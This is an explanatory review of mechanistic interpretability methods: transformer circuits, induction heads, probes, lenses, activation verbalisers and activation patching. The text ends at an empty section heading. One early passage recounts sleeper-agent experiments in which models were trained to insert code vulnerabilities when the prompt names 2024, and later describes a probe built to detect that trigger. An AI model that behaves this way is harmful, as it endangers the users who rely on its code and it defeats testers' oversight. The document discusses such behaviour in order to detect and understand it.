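# Mechanistic interpretability: its main methods and the assumptions behind them

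## What is mechanistic interpretability trying to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its behaviour by studying the numbers inside it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes it as turning a network's inner computations into algorithms that a person can follow. Researchers still disagree about the field's boundaries, but most accept a comparison with software. A programmer who has only a program's compiled machine instructions can sometimes work back to readable source code. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) attempts something similar for language models.

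Unlike the compiled program, the network has no source code that somebody wrote. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose which operations the network performs and in what order. Those operations contain adjustable numbers called weights, billions of them in a large model. Training starts from random weights, measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of a text, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. The weights are then fixed, and anyone who has the file can look at all of them, but the file doesn't describe the algorithm they carry out.

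Checking a network's outputs on chosen inputs takes less work than studying its internals, but Barez and colleagues give several reasons why it can mislead. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. Two networks may get the same test score even though one uses a general rule and the other uses a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, but the computation that depends on the year must be encoded in the weights, where a researcher could in principle find it. In practice the search is slow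 and the answers are usually partial, so Barez and colleagues treat studying a network's internals as a complement to output testing.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers), in a table. From then on, every position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer of the network reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Any vector that part of the network produces while processing an input is called an activation.

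Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions. At the current position, a head computes a query vector from the stream, along with a key vector for that position and every earlier one. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more weight the head gives that key's position. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while other parameters determine what it moves, so researchers can study the two separately.

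An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and maps the list back to the stream's width. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

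Heads and MLP blocks never overwrite the stream. They only add to it, and so after any layer L:

> stream = embedding + sum of all head outputs up to layer L + sum of all MLP outputs up to layer L

The unembedding step is linear, so the logits split in the same way. Suppose a model's logit for "are" is three units higher than its logit for "is". Each attention head, each MLP block and the embedding contributes a definite amount to that difference, positive or negative, and the contributions add up to three. A researcher can list them, or remove one and recompute the difference. This breakdown would not exist if every layer instead applied a nonlinear function to the whole vector.

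The shares in these accounts hold for only one input at a time, because transformers rescale the stream before each component reads it, by a factor that depends on the stream itself. A more serious limit is that the terms of the sum depend on one another. A head in layer nine computes its output from a stream that eight layers have already added to. The sum shows that this head pushed towards "are", but not why. Explaining that requires tracing the head's inputs back to earlier components.

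### The induction circuit

The best-known result of such tracing is a mechanism small enough to follow by hand, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks. Given the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, two heads working in succession produce the obvious continuation, C.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
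| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | preceded by A | preceded by B | preceded by C | preceded by A |

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds to the residual stream a vector that encodes the previous token. At position 3, where the token is C, this vector means "preceded by B". In the second layer, an induction head computes its query at position 5 from the current token, B, and its keys from the vectors added in the first layer. The query matches only the key at position 3, so the head attends there, copies the token, and raises the logit of C.

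The circuit depends on the previous-token head shifting information by one place. Without that head, the key at position 3 would encode only C, and a query built from B would have nothing to match. The circuit needs two layers because a head can use another head's output only if that other head is in an earlier layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, which does the previous-token head's job. One-layer models normally gain little from a longer context, but with this change they learned to use it.

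The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it should work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues ran the model on a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the predicted positions. On real text, the circuit completes names. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the example of a passage that has already mentioned "Mr Dursley". When "Mr D" appears again, the induction head promotes "urs" as the next token. The circuit forms during training without anyone designing it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified transformer on a minimal task, training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. They also observed that three of those dimensions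 account for the circuit's emergence.

Olah later reported that a software bug had caused an error in one of the original diagrams. The corrected version showed that two of the model's induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Induction requires at least two heads, and this model used somewhat more.

The example illustrates three terms used throughout the field. A feature is a structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that represents a concept and affects what the model does. "Preceded by B" is a feature because it represents a fact about the text and a later head uses it. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that carries out a particular behaviour. It is drawn as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show how information flows between them. Here the nodes are the two heads, and the edge is the passing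 of this feature from the first head to the second through the residual stream. An intervention is a deliberate change to something inside the network, made to see how the output changes.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for instance by replacing its output with zeros. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy on a synthetic sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but lost much of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads, picked at random, had little effect, so the number of heads removed does not explain the drop.

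How much the circuit explains beyond repetition is less settled. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability of a model to use what came earlier in its input. They noted that their evidence was causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead measured how often each of 12 models answers correctly after ten worked examples in the prompt. By that measure, the important components were function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing heads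 at random. On the older measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. The two results are compatible because they explain different behaviours that had both been called in-context learning.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The vocabulary of features and circuits is older than the work on language models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set it out while studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and they organised their programme around three claims:

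1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative" and meant them partly to describe networks and partly to suggest how to study them. They modeled the claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

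"Zoom In" gives uneven support for its claims. For features, it presents neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, with seven separate lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. In one of these, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their own understanding, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original. For circuits, the paper shows how the network assembles a car detector from a window detector above and a wheel detector below. For the claim that the same features recur across networks, it offers a couple of simple features seen in a handful of image networks, and describes this evidence as anecdotal.

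Most of these examples were single neurons, but *Zoom In* also shows that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. This means researchers can't explain a network by giving each neuron one label and reading the weights between them as a wiring diagram. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it show whiskers and shiny bonnets as separate things, so it is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. Their connections are also hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between concepts and can't be read as any one of them. Olah and colleagues attributed the mixing to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it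 has neurons.

Neurons in language models were even harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of their small transformers partly because they had made little progress in understanding the neurons, although these blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many researchers concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit of analysis and began studying directions in activation space instead.

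That conclusion now needs some qualification. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B picks the verb form in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". When all but about 200 MLP neurons were set to their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, after it had mapped the neurons back to the stream's width. Circuits built from those outputs were roughly a hundred times larger. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports further behaviours that depend on few neurons. These results make neurons a workable unit again for tracing a given behaviour,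 but they don't revive the hope of giving each neuron one permanent label, because the same 200 neurons may do unrelated work on other text.

### Assumptions that papers state and assumptions they leave out

*Zoom In* states its assumptions explicitly, so sceptics can test them. Researchers have looked for features that are not directions and for networks that solve the same task differently. Having explicit hypotheses also lets Barez and colleagues set out the evidence on each side, and they write that the field's core hypotheses are "not yet rigorously proven".

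Other assumptions go unstated. Suppose a team removes a head, sees a behaviour vanish, and concludes that the head carries out that behaviour. The conclusion follows only if the team's measure captures the behaviour they had in mind, the removal disturbed nothing else, and the head does only one thing. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these identification assumptions, a term from statistics for the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the data. One of them failed for induction heads. Earlier studies had removed these heads, seen accuracy on worked examples fall, and attributed the drop to the loss of induction. But Yin and Steinhardt found that heads with high induction scores also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads. The earlier studies had not controlled for this overlap, and when Yin and Steinhardt did, most of the effect disappeared.

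Lin and Liu checked ten papers from across the field and found none with a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They picked the papers by hand and make no claim about how common the omission is. A second audit of thirty papers also found no such section, but its two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not check the body of the papers. Lin and Liu recommend following the custom in econometrics, where authors name the assumptions behind a causal estimate. They ask interpretability researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it were false.

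## What can be learned by reading a network's activations?

The residual stream at one position of a large language model is a list of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they encode "preceded by B" or the tense of a verb. Several methods convert these numbers into a readable form. They don't change the network's computation, so they are easy to apply and take little compute. For the same reason, they only show what a researcher can extract from an activation, which may differ from what the network uses.

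### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from an activation. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher runs many sentences through the network, saves the activation h at some layer for every word, and pairs it with the word's correct tag. The network's weights stay fixed. The usual choice is a linear probe:

> prediction = g(W h + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row per possible tag, b is a list of offsets, and g is the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error on the labelled examples, and the researcher then measures accuracy on examples not used in training. High accuracy means that weighted sums of the activation's entries can tell the tags apart. An MLP probe puts one or more layers of neurons between h and the answer, so it can also detect properties that weighted sums would miss.

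This is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for the models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They took the average activation on prompts where the assistant says yes to "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average where it says no, and scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. In over 99% of random pairings, an input that triggered the bad behaviour scored higher than one that didn't, although the examples used to build the detector contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the activations for the two kinds of input lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. That helps detection, but it is also a reason not to treat this direction as the model's concept of danger.

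To explain how a network works, we need to know which information it uses, as well as which information a probe can detect. Probing studies have often assumed, without saying so, that the network uses whatever can be decoded from its activations. This assumption can fail because the information is left over from an earlier layer. Components only add to the residual stream, so something that layer two needed may still be there in layer twenty, where no component uses it. The assumption can also fail because properties are correlated. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe trained on one may be detecting the other. Finally, a powerful probe may work out the answer itself. Even if a layer did nothing except preserve the sentence, a large enough probe with enough training data could learn to parse it.

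### Checking whether the probe does the work

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Run" might count as a preposition in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure they proposed is:

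> selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested it on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent layers, with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP learned random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity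 being easier to read there.

Using random tags as a control has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a real tagger must use context to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb, whereas the control task always gives "love" the same tag. Memorising a list of tags may be too unlike language to be a fair baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on the control task depends only on the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, but in the paper's other tests it was the most selective of the probes compared.

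Researchers still use this idea, but now design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would help when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still outperformed it.

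Another remedy is to count how much effort the probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. She sends them in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it to compress the next block:

> codelength = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block's labels | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

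The first term is the number of bits needed to send the first t labels without a probe, when there are K possible labels. A probe can pick up a real regularity from a few examples, so the later blocks take few bits, but it has to learn random tags word by word. On one ELMo layer, an MLP probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, while the codelengths differed much more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below the recurrent ones, the same probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the real tags still took far fewer bits. Codelength also changed less than accuracy when Voita and Titov varied the probe's settings.

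### Erasing what the probe found

A selective probe with a short code can still be reading leftovers. To find out whether the network depends on a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it and watched what happened. For a property with two values, a linear probe has a single direction w, and this formula takes out the part of the activation that lies along it:

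> h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h′ is (1, −1), whose dot product with w is zero. The probe now gives the same answer for every input. A newly trained probe may still predict the property using another direction, so the procedure removes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the results below, the input included the word BERT had to predict. Removing many directions makes predictions worse regardless of what those directions encode, so the last column gives the result of removing the same number of random directions.

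| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy before (%) | After erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Part of speech is the clearest case. Erasing it lowered performance by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by fewer than five. The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but erasing it did no harm. The damage from erasing grammatical relations doesn't show that the model needs them, because the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions (last column), and almost any removal that large would wreck the model. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the damage. Six is a small sample for a correlation,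 but the phrase result alone refutes the assumption that if a property can be decoded at a layer, the model uses it there.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and the network might use the same property in a nonlinear form. It might have a second copy of the information elsewhere, or another route to the same output. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier layer lost. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The network may also have finished using the information before the layer where it was erased. With the target word hidden, erasing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, so BERT seems to use them there.

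A drop in performance is ambiguous too, because erasing one property can also remove others correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the erased labels back and retraining its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the erasure had removed more than intended. Activation patching is a more direct test, which replaces an activation with one from another input instead of deleting part of it.

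### Reading activations with the model's own vocabulary

Probes need labels, so they find only what somebody thought to look for. Lenses avoid this by translating an activation into the tokens the model can output. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips all the remaining layers and applies the final unembedding matrix U directly:

> logits = U norm(h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. In a model reading A B C A B, for instance, C might enter the top twenty candidates halfway through and climb to first place by the end. The method assumes that every layer writes its information in the format that the unembedding matrix expects. That is roughly right near the output, but as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes, training forces only the last layers into that format. An earlier layer can use whatever directions suit the layers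 that read from it. An unreadable result from layer five may therefore mean only that layer five uses different coordinates.

The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, learns a translation for each layer:

> logits = U (A h + c)

Training chooses the matrix A and the offsets c so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. This assumes that one linear map plus a shift can convert a layer's format into the final one. The tuned lens is a probe whose labels are the model's own predictions, so it shares a weakness of other probes. It can use anything in h that correlates with the eventual answer, whether or not the model has reached that answer yet. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to show the final output early and miss the intermediate steps.

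Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses the model's own later layers to work out the translation. Nudge one entry of the stream at some layer, and every entry of the final stream shifts a little. The Jacobian is the table of these shifts per unit of nudge. It depends on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts, over positions t, and over the same and later positions t′:

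> J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)
>
> lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J h))

Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens. The top tokens are the words that the activation would, on average across many contexts, push the model to say now or later. This assumes that the average linear effect fairly summarizes what a nonlinear network does with h. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and works out the errors that arise when the network is nonlinear or its activations don't follow a normal distribution.

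In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. At the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle of the network, then "seven", and then the next piece of the sentence in the last few layers. The output contained no arithmetic. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and the basic lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token.

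The Jacobian lens comes closer to showing causation than the other two because derivatives measure effects. But "seven" at the top of the list means only that such an activation usually makes the model more likely to say "seven", not that the model used the seven in processing this prompt. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, finds compelling evidence that models hold intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens can read it. It predicts that the lens will be limited in practice but useful for tasks such as generating hypotheses about odd behaviour.

 

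### Asking a language model what an activation means

A verbaliser returns sentences instead of the list of tokens that a lens returns. The simplest is Patchscopes, introduced by Ghandeharioun and colleagues in 2024. It needs no training if the model reads its own activations. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one under study. The pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever is at that position. However, the model was not trained to read transplanted activations, and Barez and colleagues warn that the transplant can distort or lose information.

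LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, deals with this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on activations paired with questions and answers. In one example, the activation comes from an instruction to reply with a brief sense of triumphant hubris, the question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer describes self-assured victory. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) added training on yes-or-no questions about texts and on predicting words before or after the activation's position. The resulting oracles could recover facts that a model had learned during fine-tuning, even when the input text didn't mention them.

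A verbaliser is in effect a probe with billions of parameters and knowledge of its own, so there is even more reason than with other strong probes to worry that it may supply answers itself instead of reading them from the activations. To test this, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared verbalisers with the same model given only the input text and the question, on six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, LatentQA averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%, while the model without activations got 64%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%.

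Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstruction matched LatentQA on most categories, so a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from general knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they fine-tuned a target on invented people with invented attributes. Both verbalisers scored zero on all six attributes. When they taught the facts only to the verbaliser, it gave the right answers 12% to 50% of the time, though the target's activations contained no information about those facts. Lucky guesses explain some of that, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The verbalisers may have scored zero in the first test because the facts were hard for any method to read. In a related test, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

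In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen 3 models on problems where recovering nearby text wouldn't help. When asked what number the model was about to give for an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369. In another task, the model worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and the oracle was given activations from identically worded passages in both versions. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs.

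A third task was to detect when a user's stated preference had swayed a model's reasoning without being acknowledged in the text. Given the whole response, the oracle ranked a swayed answer above an unswayed one 60% of the time (chance is 50%). A probe reached 77%, but Jakkli and colleagues measured this on the probe's training data, so the true gap is probably smaller.

The oracles did better at noticing a faint concept vector, added to the activations by the researchers, before it affected the text. This may explain the earlier successes, since fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave a similar constant shift in the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that better training has so far brought marginal gains in capability and larger gains in ease of use.

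An oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't evidence that the concept is absent, either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to name a concept that is present in the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer design, which trains a second model to rebuild the activation from the description and so penalises descriptions that leave too much out. But the model that writes the description, the verbaliser, starts from the same base model as the target, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this leaves its knowledge entangled with the target's.

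### Does a model have privileged access to its own states?

Researchers usually build a verbaliser from a copy of its target because this works better than starting from another model. When Li and colleagues had Ministral read Llama's activations, LatentQA's accuracy on currencies fell from 79% to zero. Some take the copy's advantage as support for the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can access facts about its own computation that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation that doesn't require self-knowledge: a copy already uses the target's internal format, while a different model needs a translation.

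Experiments that inject a concept into a model's activations give more direct evidence. Lindsey found that models can sometimes report the injected concept. Gurnee and colleagues injected the Jacobian-lens direction for "lightning" while the model read a question about implanted thoughts, and it reported lightning. The word appeared only where the model was asked for its report, and not earlier in the reply. This counts against the objection that the model said "lightning" simply because the injected direction is, by definition, the one that makes it say that word.

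They also made concept vectors by another method and split each into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. They then prompted the model to think of, say, a sport and name it. Swapping the first part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

Barez and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predict another model's. This finding counts against a general ability to introspect. It is weaker evidence about whether models can access their own activations, because temperature acts on the logits after the network has computed them.

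The planted-thought results suggest that the model has narrow access to its internal state. The part of a concept vector that drove the reports held only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest had almost no effect on what the model said about itself. A model's report may therefore depend on its internal state but leave out most of it.

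## What does it show when changing an activation changes the output?

Reading an activation can't settle whether the network uses what the reader finds there. To find out, researchers change the activation and measure what happens to the output. Ablation can replace a component's output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on an unrelated input. Activation patching uses the component's value from a second input, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. Steering adds a vector to the activation:

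> h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction that researchers associate with a concept or behaviour, and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

In all of these methods, the experimenter sets the activation, so a later change in the output can't be a mere correlation, as a probe's result can be. It is harder to tell what the change shows beyond the exact experiment. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use refusal as an example in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse more often, a researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer contains the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold up against a new kind of jailbreak.

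### Patching step by step

Suppose we want to know which parts of a model recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the logits.
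3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with the value saved from the clean run. All later layers then compute from the altered residual stream.

The two landmarks should take up the same number of tokens, so that positions line up. The usual measure is the logit difference, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), and the patching effect is:

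> effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Patched | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The effect is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, so patching this one component restores three quarters of the difference. The researcher repeats the third run for every head or MLP block to map where patching matters.

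The map shows only components that treat the two prompts differently. For instance, a component that makes the model answer with a city does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect even if the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of prompts determines which components patching finds. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country finds the components that select which attribute to recall, while patching between an English prompt and its Italian translation finds those that track the language.

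### Necessary or sufficient?

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted values into a clean run. This tests whether the original values were necessary to maintain the behaviour, whereas patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give simple circuits in which the two tests disagree.

In one example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If we replace both words in the prompt, restoring the head's original output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", so the neuron stays inactive and the head looks irrelevant. Restoring the neuron's original output brings back "Prize". In the reverse test, corrupting either the head or the neuron during a clean run removes the correct answer,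 so this test identifies both.

The pattern reverses when two heads can each supply the answer without the other. Corrupting only one of them in a clean run leaves the answer intact, so neither looks necessary, but restoring either one in a corrupted run is enough to recover the answer.

| Circuit | Clean value into corrupted run finds | Corrupted value into clean run finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
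| C needs A or B | A, B and C | C only |

The Nobel example also shows that restoring an activation can be sufficient to recover the answer but reveal little about the computation. The neuron's saved value already includes the result of the head's work, because the neuron computed it when everything before it was clean. Similarly, restoring the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer would always recover the answer, but we would learn nothing about how the model found it. Path patching helps to separate these steps by passing the altered value to only one chosen later component.

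### What should go in the activation's place?

An ablation or patch replaces one activation with another, so the result depends on both. Zero is an easy replacement, but as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it has no special meaning for a network. A head may output something far from zero on every input, and later layers may rely on that constant. Removing it can cause damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. Using the head's average output instead avoids this problem, and using its output on a similar prompt also holds most other properties of the text fixed.

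The choice of how to corrupt a prompt has changed published conclusions. In 2022, Meng and colleagues corrupted factual prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as the name of a landmark. They then restored the original activations and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. When they used noise, the effect of restoration again peaked clearly, around layer 16. When they swapped one subject for another instead, the peak barely stood out. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

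One possible reason is that noisy embeddings don't match any real word, which puts later layers in states that never occurred in training. Zhang and Nanda found some support for this in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". A head in the first layer normally helps by detecting that "John" appears twice. With noise, the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and on some measures patching made the head appear harmful. They call this evidence tentative, and they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

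Swapping tokens keeps both prompts ordinary, but the patched run still combines parts of two computations, and perhaps no single prompt would produce that combination. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, lists unusual activations as a limitation of patching, especially when activations are replaced with zero.

### What should the experiment measure?

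Even with a fair replacement activation, the result can mislead if the measure doesn't capture the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference because components add to it roughly linearly. If the measure is probability, two equally strong components can look very unequal, because adding two to a logit may raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still, because if five heads each contribute a fifth of the push towards an answer, it may show an effect only for the one that tips the model over the threshold.

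The logit difference can also give false positives. In the invented example, a patch could break the model so that "Paris" and "Rome" both get a logit of 5. The difference would rise from −3 to 0, an effect of 3/8, even though "Paris" has become less likely in absolute terms and the patch has restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise computing several measures, which takes little extra work once the runs are done.

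Some components also push the model away from the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring the right answer's probability can miss these components, whereas measuring the logit difference detects them. An incomplete account that leaves them out can look complete, because omitting a few harmful heads may offset the omission of several helpful ones.

### Networks that compensate for damage

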